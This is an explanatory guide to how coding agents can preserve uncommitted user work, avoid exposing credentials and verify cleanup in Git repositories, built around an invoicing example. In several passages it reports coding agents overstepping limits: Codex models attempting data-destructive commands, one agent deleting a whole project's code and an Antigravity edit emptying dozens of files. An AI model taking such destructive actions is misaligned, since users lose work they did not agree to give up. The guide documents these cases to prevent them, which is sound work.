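# How AI agents should preserve user work, protect secrets and verify cleanup when they edit repositories and environments

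## What an agent can lose, leak or leave behind

A coding agent, such as Claude Code, OpenAI Codex or Gemini CLI, is a program that uses a large language model to write and run code. In *What is agentic engineering?*, the software developer Simon Willison defines agents in general: "Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The tools are computer operations such as reading a file, changing it or starting a program.

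AI agents often work in projects that are already in use. The project folder may contain someone's half-finished changes and a file of passwords, and a copy of the program may be running. The request may concern one function, but the agent usually has enough access to change the rest as well. So it can write the function correctly and still overwrite user work, disclose a password, or leave behind files and running programs that nobody asked for. *User work* means everything in the project and its surroundings that the agent did not create, including whatever the user adds while the agent is working.

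### From a request to a command

A language model only produces text, so other software has to act on the disk. That software, called the *harness*, runs the model's commands, stores the session record and enforces permissions. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes the harness as the scaffold that manages context, tool use, prompts, state and control flow.

Willison's *How coding agents work* describes the agent loop. The harness first gives the model instructions and a list of tools it may request. The model writes a request for one of them. The harness finds the request in the model's text, runs it, and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then writes again. Most coding agents have a dozen or more tools, and the most powerful of these run code, such as any command a person could type into a terminal.

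Suppose a user asks for a fix to a rounding error in `src/invoice.py`. The model might request `cat src/invoice.py`, a command that prints the file. The harness runs it and returns the lines, and the model proposes an edit. The output doesn't show which lines the user saved last month and which they typed ten minutes ago. The agent has to run a different command to find that out, and it can easily start editing without doing so.

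A model's *context* is the text it receives at each step. The model keeps no memory between steps, so the harness resends the conversation so far, including command outputs. Willison adds that agents avoid changing the earlier parts because providers charge less for text they have processed recently. Command output therefore tends to stay in the context long after the agent has finished with it. The harness also keeps a *transcript*, the stored record of the session's messages, commands and outputs. If a command prints a password, the password ends up in both the context and the transcript.

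Some harnesses restrict what a command can reach. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of the company's coding models, Codex on a user's own computer runs commands by default in a sandbox that blocks network access and limits file edits to the current project folder. This protects the rest of the computer but does much less for unfinished work, which sits in the folder where the agent must be able to write.

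### Where work sits in a Git project

How much work an agent can permanently destroy depends on where the work is stored. Many software projects use Git, a program that keeps successive versions of a folder. A folder under Git's control is a *repository*, and a *commit* is a saved version with a message and an author. Git keeps the commits in a hidden subfolder named `.git`. The files the user sees and edits are the *working tree*, and they can differ from the last commit.

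Take a small invoicing program as the example repository. Its user has been working on it all afternoon and has committed none of that work:

- `src/invoice.py` and `README.md` contain new edits.
- `src/tax.py` contains one change that the user has marked for the next commit and another that the user has not.
- `notes.md` and `draft_migration.sql` are new files that Git has never had instructions to record.
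- `.env` is a text file of settings, with six variables, credentials among them.
- One *stash*, a set of changes that the user put aside earlier, is waiting in Git.
- A development server, which is a copy of the program running for testing, is listening on port 3000 (a numbered address on the user's machine).

The user now asks an agent to fix a rounding error in `src/invoice.py` and to add a test.

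The case of `src/tax.py` involves Git's staging area, or *index*, which holds the content chosen for the next commit. Git's *Recording Changes to the Repository* explains that `git add` stages a file as it is at that moment, and that later edits stay out of the index until the user runs the command again. So there are three versions of `src/tax.py`: one in the last commit, one in the index and one on disk. If the user committed now, Git would save the version in the index.

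Git already has a copy of that middle version. According to *Secrets Revealed*, a chapter on Git's internals, `git add` puts file contents into Git's database before any commit exists, and Git's glossary likewise describes the index as files whose contents Git stores as objects. The unstaged edits exist only in the working tree, so Git cannot restore them if a command overwrites the file.

`notes.md` and `draft_migration.sql` are *untracked files*. Losing them is worse, because Git holds no version of them. The `.env` file is an *ignored file*, which means an untracked file that Git leaves out of its listings because it matches a name pattern in the project's `.gitignore` file. Projects use `.gitignore` for build output, which anyone can regenerate, and also for credentials, which the agent cannot.

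A stash is safer than it sounds because Git stores it in its database as commits. One commit records the working tree and links to a second that records the index. These commits belong to no branch (a line of development with its own commits), and a user can easily forget them.

The usual way to look at all this is `git status`. In its short form it would print the following for the example:

```
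 M README.md
 M src/invoice.py
MM src/tax.py
?? draft_migration.sql
?? notes.md
```

The left column gives the state of the index and the right column the state of the working tree. `M` stands for modified, so `MM` marks a file with both staged and unstaged changes, and `??` marks an untracked file. There are five entries. (The longer default output puts `src/tax.py` under two headings, so anyone counting lines there gets six.)

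By default, `git status` does not show the ignored `.env` file, the stash or the running server. According to Git's manual, it lists ignored files only with `--ignored` and shows the number of stashes only with `--show-stash`. No option makes it show the server, because it lists paths, not running processes.

| Where the work sits | In the example | Does Git hold a copy? | Does plain `git status` show it? |
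|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | The last saved version of each tracked file | Yes | No, only differences from it |
| Index | The staged change to `src/tax.py` | Yes | Yes |
| Working tree, unstaged | Edits to `src/invoice.py` and `README.md`, the other change to `src/tax.py` | No | Yes |
| Untracked files | `notes.md`, `draft_migration.sql` | No | Yes |
| Ignored files | `.env` | No | No |
| Stash | One entry | Yes | No |
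| Outside Git | The server on port 3000 | No | No |

Six files in this project hold content that Git has no copy of: the three edited files, the two untracked files and `.env`. According to Git's introductory documentation, committed work is very difficult to lose, particularly if the user regularly copies the database to another repository, but uncommitted changes can be lost. Willison writes in *Using Git with coding agents* that "everything in git can always be undone", and concludes that trying new things carries minimal risk. This is roughly right if "in git" is read strictly, and his own advice about finding lost code covers code that somebody has committed or stashed. In the example, all of the afternoon's work except one staged change could be lost. The copies in `.git` are also files inside the project folder, so a command that deletes the folder deletes them too.

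### Four duties, and where they conflict

An agent that starts work here has four duties beyond the fix itself.

Before its first edit, an agent has to make a *starting-state record*, a list of the files, changes, processes and resources that already exist. It also has to preserve user work. To restore lost content it needs a *snapshot*, a stored copy of the file contents, because the starting-state record only lists what was there. The agent must not disclose secrets, which are values such as passwords, API keys, tokens and private keys that grant access to whoever holds them. It may have to use a secret to run the program, but it can usually do so without printing it. Finally, it has to clean up its *temporary artifacts*, the things it made to do the job that are not part of the requested result, and verify the cleanup by comparing the final state with the starting-state record. A deletion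 command that finishes without an error is weak evidence of a correct cleanup, because it may have removed too much or the wrong thing.

A list of changed file names is not enough to distinguish the agent's changes from the user's. The rounding error the agent fixes is in `src/invoice.py`, which the user has already changed. `git status` marks that file with an `M` both before and after the fix, so comparing the two listings would not reveal the agent's edit. If the agent later withdraws its fix by restoring the file from the last commit, it also erases the user's edits.

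Carrying out one of these duties in the obvious way can violate another, even though each looks like common sense on its own.

The most direct conflict is between cleanup and preservation. Suppose the agent has written its test as a new file and left behind a scratch script that it used to reproduce the error. The project now has four untracked files: two from the user, the test the user asked for, and the scratch script. Git marks all four with `??`. Running `git clean -f` would delete them all, and Git's *Stashing and Cleaning* says there is often no way to retrieve the content afterwards. Adding `-x` would delete `.env` as well. A trial run with `-n` lists the files first, but this helps only if the agent knows which ones it created. The agent can keep track with a *creation log*, a running list of every file, process, container, branch or other resource that it creates or changes.

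Agents can make this mistake when following ordinary requests. OpenAI's system card notes that instructions like "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can mask dangerous commands such as `git clean -xfd` and `git reset --hard`. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of boundary violations by coding agents, includes 1,000 test cases that request file deletion. One asks the agent to remove all Python files in a package that rely on modules it cannot resolve, so the agent has to work out which files the description covers. OpenAI also observed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt data-destructive actions when they came across the user's edits during a task. This is a developer's observation about its own models, which newer ones have since replaced, but it is concerning because the example repository already contains user edits in three tracked files before the agent starts work.

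A snapshot can copy secrets. If an agent takes one with `git stash`, the options determine how much it saves. At the starting state of the example, the plain command saves the changes to the three tracked files but leaves out `notes.md` and `draft_migration.sql`. Adding `-u` saves those two as well. Using `--all` also saves ignored files, which puts all six variables of `.env`, including the credentials, in Git's database, where the project's authors had taken care not to put them. *Stashing and Cleaning* recommends `git stash --all` as a safer option than `git clean`, which is true for preventing lost work but not for protecting secrets. Dropping the stash afterwards does not reliably remove the copy, since Git's documentation includes a recipe for finding entries dropped by mistake.

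A smaller problem is that all of these variants remove the saved changes from the working tree, so the user's afternoon of work would disappear from the editor until the agent restores it. When the agent does, the staged change to `src/tax.py` returns unstaged unless the agent adds the option `--index`.

An agent can expose secrets by reporting too thoroughly, and this is easier to miss because the agent is being conscientious. A user may reasonably want a full account of what was in the project at the start. For `notes.md`, that could include the text. But printing the text of `.env` puts the credentials into the context and the transcript, and they can spread from there. The record needs to show that the file exists and allow a later check that nobody has changed it, and neither requires printing any of its values. For example, `git status --ignored` lists the file as `!! .env` without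 showing its contents.

The agent has to delete the record and the snapshot last, or keep them until the user has seen the result. A strict cleanup would delete both because the agent created them, but the comparison requires the record, and if a file is missing, the snapshot may be the only way to recover it.

In the example, if the agent adds its test as one new file and the user has not asked for a commit, the final `git status` should list six entries, the original five and the test. The stash should still be there, `.env` should have the same six variables with the same values, and the server that the user started should still be responding on port 3000. Git users tend to read "nothing to commit, working tree clean" as a sign of a tidy job, but here it would mean that the agent had destroyed the user's afternoon of work, hidden it in a stash or committed it without asking.

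## Recording the starting state before the first edit

The agent has to record the starting state before it edits `src/invoice.py`, because a later `git status` can't distinguish the agent's edits from the user's. The commands take seconds to run, but several of their defaults leave out information the agent needs.

### What to read from Git

One command covers most of the repository:

```
git --no-optional-locks status --porcelain=v2 -z --branch --show-stash \
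    --untracked-files=all --ignored=matching --ignore-submodules=none
```

According to Git's manual, the `--porcelain` formats are meant for scripts and stay stable across versions and user settings, while the default format can change at any time. Version 2 of the format also gives the *object names* of each changed file's committed and staged versions. An object name is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content. `-z` keeps unusual file names intact, and `--branch` adds the current commit and branch.

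The most important option here is `--untracked-files=all`, because by default Git shows a new folder as a single line. If the user had twelve drafts in a new folder and the agent added a thirteenth file, the default listing would not change. Some users also configure Git to hide untracked files, and this option overrides that setting.

`--ignored=matching` makes `.env` appear, and it prints an ignored folder as one line instead of listing its contents, which may include thousands of installed packages. Because the output doesn't show the files inside, an agent that is going to write in an ignored folder should list it separately. Without `--no-optional-locks`, `git status` also rewrites the index to speed up later commands, and the lock it holds while writing can cause a Git command the user is running to fail.

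This output has no line for an unfinished merge or rebase. Files with unresolved conflicts appear in lines that begin with `u`, but once the user has resolved them they look like ordinary staged changes, so the agent has to check separately. `git rev-parse -q --verify MERGE_HEAD` prints a commit if a merge is under way, and a rebase keeps its state in a folder called `rebase-merge` or `rebase-apply`. Git's worktree documentation advises against guessing where such files are and recommends getting the path from `git rev-parse --git-path`. This check is worth making even for a small task, because a plain `git commit` in the middle of a merge concludes the merge.

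The agent should record staged and unstaged changes separately, using `git diff --cached` for staged changes and `git diff` for unstaged ones. `src/tax.py` has one change of each kind, and a careless `git add` would merge them. Both commands print file contents, so the agent should send their output to files instead of into its context.

The agent should record the object name of each stash's commit. A count wouldn't reveal that the agent had dropped the user's only stash and made one of its own, because the count would still be one. The name `stash@{0}` wouldn't reveal it either, because Git gives that name to whichever stash is newest.

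A repository can also have several *worktrees*, which are working trees attached to the same `.git` folder. They share most of Git's named references, including the stash list, so an agent that clears the stashes in one worktree clears them for all. A *submodule* is a repository nested inside another. The status command flags a submodule that contains modified or untracked files but doesn't list those files, so the agent has to run the command again inside each submodule it may touch.

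### Processes, ports, containers and packages

Git doesn't track running servers, so the agent needs another command to record the one on port 3000. On macOS and Linux, `lsof -nP -iTCP -sTCP:LISTEN` lists the programs listening for connections, with their process IDs.

A process number alone doesn't reliably identify a process, because operating systems reuse these numbers. The agent should also record the process's start time. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) describes a system for running coding agents that stores both values for each connected agent so that it can recognise a reused number.

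Some of these listings can leak credentials. People pass passwords as command-line arguments, so the agent should have `ps` print the program's name (`comm`), not the full command (`args`). The record needs only container names and states, so the agent should use `docker ps -a` rather than `docker inspect`, which also prints environment variables.

| Item | Command | What it makes possible to prove later |
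|---|---|---|
| Commit and branch | The status command above | The agent made no commit and left the user on the same branch |
| Merge or rebase | `git rev-parse -q --verify MERGE_HEAD`, and a look for the rebase folders | The user's half-finished merge is still waiting |
| Untracked and ignored files | The status command above | Which new files appeared after the start, and that none of the old ones disappeared |
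| Staged and unstaged changes | `git diff --cached` and `git diff` | The next commit would still contain what the user chose |
| Stashes | `git stash list --format='%H %gs'` | The same entries exist, not just the same number |
| Worktrees | `git worktree list --porcelain -z` | The agent removed its own worktrees and no others |
| Submodules | `git submodule status --recursive` | Each one is at the same commit |
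| Processes and ports | `lsof` as above, then `ps -o pid,lstart,comm -p` with the process number | The user's server is the same process and not a restarted copy |
| Containers | `docker ps -a --no-trunc` | Which containers the agent started |
| Packages | `pip freeze`, or the equivalent for the language | Which versions the task changed |

### Two snapshots that leave the files in place

The agent needs a snapshot to restore `notes.md` if it goes missing, because the record can only show that the file is gone. Taking the snapshot has to leave the user's files in place, which rules out an ordinary `git stash`.

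The simplest candidate is `git stash create`. In the example it works like this:

1. Git writes a commit that holds the index, including the staged version of `src/tax.py`.
2. Git writes another commit that holds the tracked files as they are on disk, including the user's edits to `README.md`, `src/invoice.py` and `src/tax.py`.
3. Git prints the object name of the commit from step 2, and the agent copies it into the record. The files, the index and the stash list stay as they were.

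If `$id` holds the printed name, `git show "$id:src/invoice.py"` prints the user's version of that file and `git show "$id^2:src/tax.py"` prints the staged version of the other. `git stash create` leaves out the untracked files `notes.md`, `draft_migration.sql` and `.env`, so it saves only three of the six files that hold content Git has no copy of. According to Git's documentation, the option that includes untracked files works only with `push` and `save`, which also remove those files from the working tree. If there are no tracked changes, `git stash create` prints nothing, so a script has to check that it received a name.

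A better method uses a temporary index. Git normally builds a commit from the index, but the environment variable `GIT_INDEX_FILE` makes it use a different file. The agent can stage everything there without disturbing what the user has staged:

```
rec=$(mktemp -d)            # a new folder that only this user can open
mkdir "$rec/objects"
cp -p "$(git rev-parse --git-path index)" "$rec/index"
(
  export GIT_ALTERNATE_OBJECT_DIRECTORIES="$(git rev-parse \
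         --path-format=absolute --git-path objects)"
  export GIT_OBJECT_DIRECTORY="$rec/objects"
  export GIT_INDEX_FILE="$rec/index"
  git write-tree            # prints the tree of staged versions
  git add -A
  git write-tree            # prints the tree of files on disk
)
```

A *tree* is Git's stored listing of a folder, with the object name of each file's content. The command runs `git write-tree` twice because a tree holds only one version of each file, and `src/tax.py` has two worth saving. The tree of files on disk covers five of the six files. It omits `.env` because `git add` skips ignored files.

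The agent copies the user's index instead of starting with an empty one because some projects track files that match their own ignore patterns, and `git add -A` would leave those files out of an empty index. (A short script by the developer Manishearth also starts from a copy.) The parentheses in the script confine the variables to these few commands. If `GIT_INDEX_FILE` stayed set, the agent's later `git add` commands would update the wrong index.

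According to Git's documentation, `GIT_OBJECT_DIRECTORY` sets the location of the object folder, which is usually `.git/objects`. Pointing it to the agent's own folder stores the new copies there, and the "alternate" variable lets Git read the user's existing objects. Git doesn't copy content it can already find among those objects, so if someone deletes the whole project, the five new file versions survive in the agent's folder, but the unchanged files and the staged version of `src/tax.py` do not.

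Neither `git write-tree` nor `git stash create` works during an unresolved conflict, because both write the index as a tree, which requires a fully merged index (Git, 2023). An agent that finds unresolved conflicts can copy the files with `cp`, but asking the user whether to start at all is better. Both commands also miss uncommitted work inside submodules, because a tree stores only a submodule's commit.

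Before the first edit, the agent should read a file back from the snapshot. It can do this quickly by running `git show` on the tree's copy of `notes.md` and comparing the output with the file on disk.

### Why a snapshot can disappear

`git stash create` returns an object name but, according to Git's manual, does not store it "anywhere in the ref namespace". A *ref* is a name, such as a branch or a tag, that points to an object. Git's housekeeping command, `git gc`, keeps every object reachable from a ref or the index, and by default deletes unreachable objects once they are more than two weeks old. Ordinary commands run it automatically when the repository holds more than about 6,700 loose objects. `git gc --prune=now` deletes unreachable objects regardless of age.

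Two weeks is plenty for a task that ends the same afternoon. It may not be enough if the agent finishes on a Friday and the user comes back from a holiday three weeks later to find a file missing. The agent can protect the snapshot by giving it a ref of its own:

```
git update-ref refs/agent-snapshots/invoice-fix "$id"
```

`git stash store` would also keep the snapshot, but it puts the agent's entry on top of the user's stash list, where the next `git stash pop` would apply it. A private ref is less of a problem, though `git push --mirror` would send it to the remote server with every other ref. A snapshot in a separate object directory needs no ref, because housekeeping in the user's repository doesn't touch that directory.

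### Credentials in snapshots and hashes

A snapshot of untracked files also copies any secrets in them, such as an access token pasted into `notes.md` or credentials in a `.env.local` that the project's ignore patterns miss. If the snapshot uses the separate object directory, deleting that directory removes the copies. Otherwise, `git add -A` writes them to `.git/objects`, and deleting the temporary index doesn't remove them. They stay there for at least two weeks, and probably much longer in an inactive repository, where Git seldom runs garbage collection.

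A hash in the record can leak a secret. The usual way to show that a file hasn't changed is to store its hash and compute it again later. A hash can't be reversed, but anyone can hash guesses and compare. If `.env` contains a four-digit PIN, a laptop can hash all 10,000 possible values in well under a second. Hashing the whole file adds little protection when the project publishes a template of its `.env` with everything except the secret values, as many do. Long random keys are safe from this kind of guessing, but the agent can't tell whether a secret is long and random without reading it. Git's object names have the same weakness, so the output of `git hash-object .env` doesn't belong in the transcript either.

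A *keyed hash* avoids the problem. It mixes a random key into the computation, so that guesses are useless to anyone who has only the result:

```
head -c 32 /dev/urandom > "$rec/key"
python3 -c 'import hmac,sys; k,f=[open(p,"rb").read() for p in sys.argv[1:]]
print(hmac.new(k,f,"sha256").hexdigest())' "$rec/key" .env
```

The keyed hash can appear in the transcript as long as the key stays in its file. For `.env`, the record should contain the path, the permissions, the number of variables and the keyed hash. Variable names are useful too, but the agent should get them with a `.env` parser. A search for text before an equals sign can print part of a multi-line private key, because such keys often end in an equals sign.

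These records can't restore `.env`. If the task includes a command that might delete or rewrite the file, the agent needs a copy in the protected folder, and it can then use `cmp -s` to compare the two without printing anything. Because this puts a second copy of the credentials on the disk, an agent that only runs tests is better off with the keyed hash.

The agent should keep its record of the starting state in a folder outside the project. In the working tree, the record would show up as an untracked file, and `git clean` could delete it. Inside `.git`, it would be hidden but would be lost if the project folder were deleted. The agent's context is the worst place, because harnesses shorten long sessions. A folder created with `mktemp -d` is good enough for a task that takes an afternoon, but some systems empty their temporary folder at restart, so longer tasks need a folder in the user's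 home directory. If a sandbox blocks writes outside the project, the harness has to keep the record.

### What existing tools save

Several coding agents take snapshots automatically. OpenOxide's *Undo and Redo*, a design document for a planned agent, compares three of them based on their source code. It covers a single revision of each, so current releases may behave differently.

Aider, an open-source agent, saves the user's work in ordinary Git commits. Before it edits, it commits the user's pending changes to the files in the conversation, and afterwards it commits its own edits separately. This keeps the two sets of changes apart, but Aider writes to the user's branch without being asked. In the example, a session about `src/invoice.py` would add a commit of half-finished work and leave four entries in `git status` instead of five. The `/undo` command reverts only Aider's latest commit.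 It does not work if the user has pushed that commit, if one of its files has newer edits, or if the commit created a file.

OpenAI's Codex saved snapshots as hidden "ghost commits". OpenAI's code change *feat: git tooling for undo* describes them as commits that no branch or tag points to, so they don't alter the history and can be pruned. It also lets the caller force ignored files, which could include `.env`, into the snapshot. By OpenOxide's account, Codex took a snapshot before each turn, listed the untracked files that already existed so that undo would not delete them, and skipped untracked files over 10 MiB and untracked folders with more than 200 files. Undo restored the exact earlier state, so it also erased any edits the user had made since. A test in the code confirmed that OpenAI intended this.

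OpenOxide considers this the most robust of the three designs, but Codex no longer offers it to users. According to *Error Recovery and Rollback Patterns for Codex CLI*, OpenAI removed the experimental `/undo` command after it caused more problems than it solved. As of version 0.125 (April 2026), the command had no production-ready replacement, and a request for one had 92 votes.

One of the workarounds in the same article, a script that the harness runs before each edit or shell command, would damage the example repository. The script stashes everything, immediately restores it with `git stash pop`, and commits the result to the current branch. The first run would commit the user's entire afternoon of work, including the two untracked files. If the agent's next command changes nothing, the second run has nothing to stash, so `git stash pop` restores the top entry on the list, which the user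 had stashed earlier. The script then commits that as well. Agents should take snapshots with commands that never touch the user's stash list.

OpenCode, another open-source agent, comes closest to the temporary-index method. It keeps a separate hidden repository whose working tree is the user's project, and before each turn it runs `git add .` and `git write-tree` there. To revert, it restores the changed files one at a time and deletes any that the tree doesn't contain. OpenOxide points out that this deletion is risky because OpenCode can't tell a file the agent created from one the user created in the meantime. The restoring code has also had a serious bug in which redoing a reverted change from a subfolder overwrote files in other folders with stale versions. In February 2026, ryanwyler opened a pull request to fix it, then closed it that month to resubmit it from another copy of the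 code.

According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot CLI starts its work on each prompt by taking a snapshot of the workspace, which the user can restore with `/undo`.

Zhao's Aegis OS, from October 2026, gives each agent its own copy of the project and keeps a baseline copy to compare against. An early version found which files an agent had changed by reading every file in the user's project, the agent's copy and the baseline, which took 542 milliseconds for 1,000 files. The current version compares each file's size and modification time with those of its baseline copy and reads the content only when it has to, which takes 7.0 milliseconds. Zhao took these measurements himself, on a virtual machine, but the method is plausible because Git's index does much the same.

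Comparing size and timestamp can miss an edit that keeps a file the same size and happens so soon after the copy that the timestamp looks the same. Aegis OS therefore trusts matching timestamps only if the file was last modified more than two seconds before the copy, and compares the contents of anything newer. It can still miss an edit if an agent keeps the file the same size and deliberately restores its old timestamp. Zhao considers this safe, and in his system it is, because an edit that the comparison misses never reaches the user's project. But when an agent works directly in the user's folder, the missed edit is already there. In that setting, size and timestamp are fine for quickly finding files that may have changed, but proving that a file is unchanged requires hashing its content.

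### When the undo button fails

Two reports from users of Antigravity, Google's development environment for coding agents, suggest that a product's undo feature shouldn't be the only snapshot. _Z11, in *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, describes a batch edit in which the agent ran a line of Python equivalent to this:

```
open(path, "w").write(transform(open(path, "r").read()))
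```

Python opens the file for writing, which empties it, before reading it. About 54 source files were affected, many reduced to a single newline, and the Git diff showed roughly 6,000 deleted lines. The user pressed "Undo changes up to this point" but saw no effect or error message. Restoring the files from Git recovered only the committed versions, so the uncommitted work was lost.

The other report, a forum thread titled *Bug Report*, concerns the "Restore" button on an earlier message. The confirmation dialog offered to delete files that later turns had changed, but the user had expected the button to restore the files' earlier content. A second user lost files this way twice in one day and recovered them from Git.

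Both reports are forum posts without logs. Google's staff could not reproduce the first problem and asked for more detail. They later wrote that the second should be resolved. Anyone can check the Python error, though, which would empty the files on any machine. The temporary-index snapshot would have saved the uncommitted work in the first case, whatever the undo button did. But OpenOxide notes that none of its three tools can reverse a database change, an installed package or a network request.

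### How much to record for a small task

An agent that is only answering a question about the code doesn't need to record anything, because it changes nothing. To fix one function, it only needs to run the status command and take a snapshot. If it is going to run the program, it also needs to record the keyed hash and the port. Listing every container and package on the machine would only fill the context. The full procedure is for wide-reaching tasks, such as reformatting the whole project, rebasing a branch or upgrading dependencies.

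A practical rule is to record whatever the planned commands could change, and to extend the record before running a command that could change anything else. If the rounding fix turns out to need a new package, the agent lists the installed packages before installing it. In very large repositories the search for untracked files can take several seconds, and Git offers a cache to speed it up. Turning the search off would also save time, but the record would then miss untracked files, which Git can't restore.

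For the example, the record could look like this, with shortened and invented hashes:

```
recorded      16:42:10
commit        4f1c9e2 on main; no merge or rebase in progress
README.md            .M   disk 7d20b1c
src/invoice.py       .M   disk c95e0a4
src/tax.py           MM   index 18fa6d3   disk e2b7790
draft_migration.sql  ?    disk 5c3d8ef
notes.md             ?    disk a06f412
.env                 !    6 variables, mode 600, keyed hash 3be91d07
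stashes       1: 90d4c6b
worktrees     1; submodules: none
port 3000     process 48213, python3, started 13:05:22
containers    not checked, the task uses none
packages      not checked, the task installs none
snapshot      staged tree 6ab2f35, disk tree d81c07e, in the record folder
```

"None" and "not checked" mean different things in the starting record. If a container is found at the end, "none" means it appeared during the task, while "not checked" leaves open who started it.

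The snapshot also lets the agent separate its own edits to `src/invoice.py` from the user's. After the agent sets the snapshot's object directory again, `git diff d81c07e -- src/invoice.py` compares the file on disk with the version the user had at 16:42. If the user hasn't edited the file since then, the output shows only the agent's changes.

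## Editing around work the agent did not create

The snapshot can separate the agent's edits to `src/invoice.py` from the user's only until the user saves the file again, and users do keep working. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found repository changes attributed to the user in 59.0% of the sessions in a published collection of real coding-agent sessions. The figure doesn't show how many of those changes were made to files the agent was also editing, but an agent that assumes nobody else is changing the repository will often be wrong.

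### Working out whose change it is

A file doesn't reliably show who changed it. An agent's commands normally run under the user's account, so the operating system records the same owner for the agent's files and the user's, and the modification time shows only when a file was last saved. `git blame`, which lists the author of each line, labels every uncommitted line "Not Committed Yet". The agent can't rely on its context either, because the harness may have shortened it since the edit.

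The agent can settle it by comparing the starting-state record, the creation log and the file as it is now. For this to work, the log needs the file's object name before and after each edit, and the agent has to keep a copy of each version it writes. In the example, the log might look like this, again with invented hashes:

```
16:48:30  edited   src/invoice.py     c95e0a4 -> 3f6b810
16:49:15  created  scratch_repro.py   b41e77c
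16:50:02  created  test_rounding.py   92d0fa6
```

The record also has `src/invoice.py` at c95e0a4, so the agent started from the version in the snapshot. At 16:56, before a last test run, the agent runs `git hash-object src/invoice.py` and gets 70ac9d2 instead of 3f6b810, which means someone else has changed the file in the meantime. If the agent edits the file again, the new log entry starts at 70ac9d2 while the previous one ends at 3f6b810, and that mismatch marks the other person's change.

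Any change that is in neither the record nor the log belongs to someone else. A new `rates.csv` that the agent never logged is user work, even if it looks like a leftover from a test. The agent created `test_rounding.py`, but if the file no longer matches 92d0fa6, someone has since edited it, and the agent can't treat it as its own to overwrite. If `notes.md` has disappeared without a deletion in the log, the user may have deleted it on purpose, so the agent should mention that the file is missing rather than restore it.

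Commands can write files that the agent never mentions. A test run creates cache folders, and installing a package can rewrite the file that lists exact package versions. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and concluded that neither users nor agents can reliably tell what a command does to the filesystem. An agent can reduce the problem by running the status command before and after any command that might write files, and logging the difference.

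An agent that forgets which files it created will mistake its own files for the user's and leave them behind, which is untidy but loses nothing. Mistaking the user's files for its own is much worse. One agent in Zhong and colleagues' collection was asked to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code.

### Three sets of changes in `src/invoice.py`

At 16:42 the file contains this code:

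```
def line_total(price, quantity, discount=0):
    net = price * quantity * (1 - discount)
    return round(net, 2)

def format_total(amount):
    return f"{amount:.2f}"
```

The user added the discount this afternoon and hasn't committed it. The rounding error is in `round(net, 2)`. Python stores 2.675 as a number very slightly below 2.675, so `round(2.675, 2)` returns 2.67 and the invoice comes out a cent short. The agent imports Python's decimal arithmetic and replaces that one line:

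```
    return float(Decimal(str(net)).quantize(Decimal("0.01"), ROUND_HALF_UP))
```

At 16:53 the user changes the last line of the file so that totals end in "EUR". The file now differs from the last commit in three ways, and plain `git diff` mixes them in one listing. Comparing neighbouring versions separates them:

| Earlier version | Later version | What the comparison shows | Whose change |
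|---|---|---|---|
| Last commit | Snapshot from 16:42 | The discount | The user's |
| Snapshot from 16:42 | The agent's saved copy from 16:48 | The new rounding and its import | The agent's |
| The agent's saved copy | The file on disk at 16:56 | "EUR" in the total | Someone else's, almost certainly the user's |

The same versions let the agent withdraw its fix without touching the rest. If the record folder holds the snapshot's version as `start.py` and the agent's version as `agent.py`, this command does it:

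```
git merge-file -p src/invoice.py "$rec/agent.py" "$rec/start.py" > "$rec/undone.py"
```

`git merge-file` takes the changes that lead from the second file to the third and applies them to the first. Here those changes are the agent's fix in reverse, so the result keeps both the discount and "EUR". The command exits with the number of conflicts, or 0 if there are none. The output has to go to a new file, because redirecting it to `src/invoice.py` would empty that file before Git read it.

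If the user now asks the agent to commit only the fix, the agent can't simply do so, because the fix uses the variable `net`, which exists only in the user's uncommitted code. Running `git commit src/invoice.py` would also commit the discount and "EUR". The agent has to explain this and let the user choose between committing the discount first and having the agent write a separate version of the fix for the old code.

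### A decision rule

Once the agent knows that a change isn't its own, what it should do depends on where the change is and when it appeared.

| Where the other person's change is | It was there at the start | It appeared during the task |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated file | Leave it alone | Leave it alone and mention it at the end |
| Same file, different lines | Edit only the lines the task needs | Read the file again, then edit only those lines |
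| Same lines, and the task can keep what the change does | Build on the user's version | Read the file again, adapt the fix, rerun the tests and tell the user |
| Same lines, and the task would undo the change | Ask before editing | Stop and ask |

Leaving a file alone includes not reformatting or staging it. Running a formatter over the whole project can change `README.md`, and `git add -A` changes what the user's next commit will contain.

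When the user and the agent change different lines in the same file, the way the agent writes matters most. Some editing tools replace an exact piece of text and leave the rest of the file as it is. If the user has changed that text, the replacement fails. A tool that writes the whole file from the model's context puts back the version the agent read earlier, and would erase "EUR" without warning. The agent should also check the hash immediately before it writes. No check can find text that the user has typed but not saved, because it isn't on disk.

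The discount falls in the third row because the agent can correct the rounding and keep the discount. Suppose instead that the user had replaced `round(net, 2)` with `int(net * 100) / 100`, which always rounds down. That might be the bug the user wants fixed or a rule the accountant asked for, and running the tests won't show which. The agent should leave the line as it is, show the user both versions and ask a question that takes one word to answer.

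### The Codex rules and the cost of stopping

OpenAI (2025) published its own rules for this situation in the prompt for Codex, the instructions that the harness gives the model before the user's request. The prompt warns that the working tree may already contain changes. In paraphrase, the rules are:

- Never revert changes you didn't make unless the user explicitly asks, because the user made them.
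- If you are committing or editing and there are unrelated changes, don't revert them.
- If the changes are in files you have touched recently, read them carefully and work out how to build on them.
- If they are in unrelated files, ignore them.
- If you notice unexpected changes while you are working, stop immediately and ask the user how to proceed.

The prompt also forbids `git reset --hard` and similar commands without the user's approval.

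Most of this agrees with the table above, but the last rule is stricter. It makes no exception for unrelated files, although under the previous rule the model should ignore changes there. The two rules are compatible if the earlier one covers changes that were present at the start and the last one covers changes that appear later. But an agent needs a record of the starting state to tell these apart. Without one, if it first runs `git status` halfway through the task and sees an edited `README.md`, it can't know whether to ignore the edit or stop.

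Tech Dev Notes' copy of the same prompt file from Codex version 0.148.0-alpha.5 still has the instruction to stop, along with a newer ban on amending commits without an explicit request. But Codex uses different prompts for different models, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* now recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for the most demanding tasks. The newest model's prompt may not include the rule, so anyone who relies on it should check the prompt for the model in use or put the rule in the project's own instructions.

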